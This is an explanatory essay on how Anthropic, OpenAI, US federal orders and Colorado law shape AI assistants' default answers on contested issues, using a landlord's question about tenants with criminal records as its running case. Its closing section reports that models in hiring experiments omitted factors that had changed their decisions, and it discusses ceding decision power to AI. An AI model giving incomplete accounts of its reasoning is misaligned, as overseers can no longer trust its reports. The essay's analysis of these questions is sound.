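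*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions, use neutral terms and present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". By default, Claude should not share personal opinions on issues such as abortion. The document also lists, in no particular order, values for Claude to weigh, including equal treatment of all individuals, protection of vulnerable groups and people's autonomy.

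All three of those values apply to the landlord's question, and they support different answers. Claude must also decide whether tenant screening is a contested political topic, in which case it should lay out both sides, or mainly a legal question, in which case it should state the law. The constitution has no rule on criminal records, because Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules.

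The rental applicant has less protection under the constitution than the landlord. Askell and colleagues tell Claude never to facilitate illegal discrimination against users, even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise. But the landlord is the user here, and the applicant is a third party who never sees the conversation. Claude should still give weight to third parties' interests and avoid harming them, though it should do this by weighing harms against benefits rather than as a firm default.

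The constitution's exercise of imagining 1,000 people sending the same message suits this problem well. Askell and colleagues suggest it because Claude's answers are "more like policies than individual choices". Of 1,000 landlords asking about criminal records, some want to obey the law, some want reassurance about a decision they have made, and a few may want a lawful-sounding way to refuse Black applicants. An answer that explains the legal limits and asks how old and relevant the conviction is would help the first group without giving the last one a pretext.

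OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it rewrote in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included rules to "uphold fairness" and to assume an objective point of view.

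The new Model Spec also limits how far the model may decide what someone really wants. OpenAI warns that a model which does so privately undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences a user has overlooked and help them reflect. It could tell the landlord, for example, that a blanket ban would exclude many reliable tenants, and then leave the choice to them. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases.

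Both companies keep the power to change these documents. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say when the parties instructing Claude disagree about safety. A commentary on the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that it is unclear what sources Anthropic's more specific guidelines draw on.

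Published rulings are easier to criticise than an engineer's deletion of a column. OpenAI wrote in March 2026, when explaining its approach, that people need to understand why AI treats them as it does so that they can raise concerns about fairness. But the rental applicant could read the whole Model Spec and still not know that an assistant had advised the landlord. The documents also describe how the companies intend their models to behave, which can differ from how they do behave. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

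### Asking the public

Both companies have tried to bring the public into these decisions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

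The software, Polis, groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Its measure of consensus is roughly the product of the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 800 members and another 200:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.46 |

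A simple majority vote would favour the first statement, while Polis favours the second. Polis's method protects the smaller group but tends to remove the most contested questions. Participants split over whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, so neither position entered the public's constitution. The statements that AI should actively correct historical injustices and that it should not be trained on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) also failed, because too few people agreed with them overall. These votes did not settle how an AI should answer a landlord's question about criminal records.

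The researchers trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. In 2024, Anthropic used one principle from the exercise for Claude 3, on being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, but it did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

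OpenAI's study in 2025 was larger in geographical scope but gave participants less freedom. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each. The process worked as follows:

1. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and generated four answers to each.
2. Participants ranked the four answers and explained their choices.
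3. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
4. Researchers, and separately an automated system, turned the disagreements into proposed changes.
5. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and decided which to adopt.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, random ranking would have produced 50% agreement, so 80% is substantial. But OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may have influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's text. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

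OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the adopted changes concerned guidance on political content. OpenAI had a fair reason to be cautious, because someone judging a single reply can't see the risk that a model will produce tailored propaganda for millions of people. But the company didn't show participants its final wording, so they never confirmed that it expressed their views.

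Both exercises were consultations on Arnstein's ladder of participation. They reached more people than Amsterdam's council did, but recruiting people by country or age does not ensure that the sample includes anyone who has been refused a flat because of an old conviction.

### Federal orders on "woke AI"

The US government can influence these defaults as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily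 see them.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance requiring agencies to put the principles into contracts. Agencies must also obtain basic documents from vendors, such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how a model works, and a way for users to report bad answers. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down. The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions and specifications, so a published constitution may count in a company's favour.

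This is less restrictive than the order's title suggests, because it does not regulate what companies sell to customers other than the government. But maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive, so the terms could also affect the assistant that the landlord uses. The neutrality principle also contains a judgement about which views count as dogma. DEI is the only one it names, although the view that landlords should always be free to reject former prisoners is also a value judgement.

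A further order in December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list burdensome ones, including any that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". It also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when such laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration had to challenge these laws in court or ask Congress to override them.

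### Whether anti-bias duties make models lie

The argument is partly plausible. A model may find a real difference between groups, and a law that makes its developer liable for unequal effects gives the developer a reason to hide it. Developers can overcorrect even without such a law. In February 2024, Google suspended its image generator's ability to depict people after it had drawn Second World War German soldiers as Black and Asian. The July 2025 order cited failures of this kind.

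The argument is weaker for decisions, because a decision is not true or false. Suppose 12% of applicants with a criminal record will miss rent, compared with 9% of the rest, and a fifth of applicants have a record. A landlord accepts anyone whose risk is below 10%, which excludes everyone with a record. If that rule has an unlawful disparate impact, the landlord's software could comply in several ways:

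| Change | Risk given for an applicant with a record | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to 13% | 12% | Yes |
| Leave records out | 9.6% | Yes, as the average for all applicants |
| Keep records but report a lower figure | 9% | No |

Only the last change introduces a falsehood. The 9.6% figure is less precise than the 12% figure, but it is a correct average for a larger group. The 12% is also an average, for people whose individual risks vary. In the Los Angeles pension case, the Supreme Court barred the extra charge for women without disputing the mortality tables.

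An output can match the data and still mislead, as COMPAS scores may if they track arrests rather than crimes. Correcting a similar fault in the landlord's software would make its output more accurate about what the landlord wants to know.

The argument does hold in ordinary conversation. If someone asks an assistant whether tenants with records miss rent more often, a law that pushed the developer to train it to say no would force a false statement. Legislators can avoid this by regulating the use of AI in decisions and leaving general answers alone. Colorado's original act largely did so. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as housing and jobs. It exempted chatbots that provided information and were subject to a policy against discriminatory content, unless they made such decisions or were a substantial factor in them.

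### The end of Colorado's original AI Act

Colorado passed its AI anti-discrimination law in May 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional disparate impact. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. xAI argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change its model Grok's outputs on racial justice, according to *DOJ Joins xAI Lawsuit to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*.

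Two weeks later the federal government joined the suit. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said it was illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (MLex, *US DOJ joins xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado AI law*, 2026). The legal claim was that the act violated equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate in order to avoid disparities, and that it allowed discrimination that promotes diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

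The first part would threaten disparate-impact liability in general, well beyond one state law. The Supreme Court upheld such liability for housing but warned that relying on statistics alone could push people towards quotas. The second part is narrower and harder to answer. A law treats people differently by race if it forbids a landlord's software from disfavouring one race but lets it favour another for the sake of diversity. The Court has viewed such treatment with increasing suspicion.

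No court had decided either point when the legislature voted to replace the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that in late April xAI, the federal government and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines, and that a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until two weeks after any decision on a preliminary injunction. By 9 May both chambers had passed SB 26-189, which AlgeriaTech describes as covering a narrower category of "automated decision-making technology". Rocky Mountain Voice reported that an earlier draft from the governor's working group had dropped the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination.

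The original act therefore never took effect, and its repeal removed the target of xAI's suit. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The privacy group EPIC notes that the attorney general must write rules before then and is the only one who can enforce the law, that many industries are exempt, and that individuals cannot sue under it. If a Denver landlord rejected an applicant on an assistant's advice, the applicant would have to rely on the state's older housing laws, including its limits on the use of criminal records. Those laws bind the landlord whether or not software was involved, and they are clearer on such a case than either AI act.

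### Testing for political even-handedness

Developers also test whether their models treat political views alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching one topic from opposing sides. One prompt might ask for an essay on why landlords should be free to reject people with criminal records, and the other for an essay on why they should not. Another model checks whether the two replies are equally detailed and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either is a refusal.

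Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness in a test reported by Fortune (2025), compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's 2026 models scored 95% and 96%, according to TokenFeed. Anthropic had instructed Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to describe opposing views in terms their holders would recognise.

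Others have used different standards:

| Test | Material | Who judged | What counted as slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unequal help, missing counterarguments, refusals |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | GPT-5 | Five faults, such as stating political opinions as its own or dismissing the user's view |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025 | Answers by 24 models to 30 questions | About 10,000 Americans | Whatever the respondent perceived as slanted |

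OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. But respondents in the survey by Westwood and colleagues saw a left-leaning slant in most models' answers to most of the questions, and many Democrats saw it too. The results don't strictly conflict, because the survey covered earlier models and used only political questions, while most ChatGPT queries aren't about politics. Still, they show how much a finding of bias depends on who sets the standard. In each of the two company tests, the developer chose the topics, defined the faults and supplied the judge.

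Anthropic released its test so that others could run or change it. It found that GPT-5's grades matched Claude's 92% of the time, and that human raters agreed with each other less often. This consistency is useful, but two models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

The paired method also measures symmetry, which is the wrong standard when the evidence favours one side. A model asked to argue that a 20-year-old conviction predicts missed rent, and then that it does not, can write two equally confident essays and get full marks for even-handedness. Warren's findings support only the second essay. Anthropic partly addresses this in its constitution by asking for factual accuracy as well as balance, but the even-handedness score doesn't include accuracy. A model that had passed the test could still misinform a landlord who asked only for the first essay.

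### Whether a model should judge its own reasons

If people cannot review every answer, a capable model might review its own. It could detect that it was about to agree with a landlord only because the landlord sounded certain, or that a concern about "neighbourhood fit" was a proxy for race. Models already do some of this when they grade other models' answers against a constitution, a written set of principles.

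How much control people should hand to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, November 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Newsweek reported that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, November 2026).

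Advice to a landlord does not fit neatly on either side of Amodei's distinction. Answering one question is a task, but if a million landlords ask and most follow the advice, the assistant's default works much like a housing policy that no legislature voted on. This could happen without anyone deliberately handing over power.

The case for letting models decide is that they may become better judges than the people who decide now. A model can read every study of tenants with criminal records and apply the same standard to each applicant, which few landlords do. Askell and colleagues expect to give Claude more latitude as its judgement becomes easier to check. For now they ask it to keep to conventional behaviour in most cases, because it often lacks context, cannot verify what people tell it and may repeat an error across many conversations. They also warn that a series of plausible steps can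 lead to a harmful conclusion.

A model reviews its own reasons using judgement that came from the same training. If raters rewarded deference, the model may find deference reasonable. Its account of its reasons may also be incomplete. In the hiring experiments, models left out factors that had changed their decisions. Self-review is therefore most useful for finding problems that someone else can confirm. Changing the applicant's race in the landlord's question and comparing the two answers is a better test than asking the model whether race mattered.

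Even an accurate review would not settle how much risk a landlord should accept to give a former prisoner a home. The model can separate what the law forbids, what studies of tenants have found, and what choice remains. Wang and Altman would leave that choice to humans, and Amodei says he would do the same for decisions about how society is governed. At present, the people who set the default answer work for the companies that sell the assistant.
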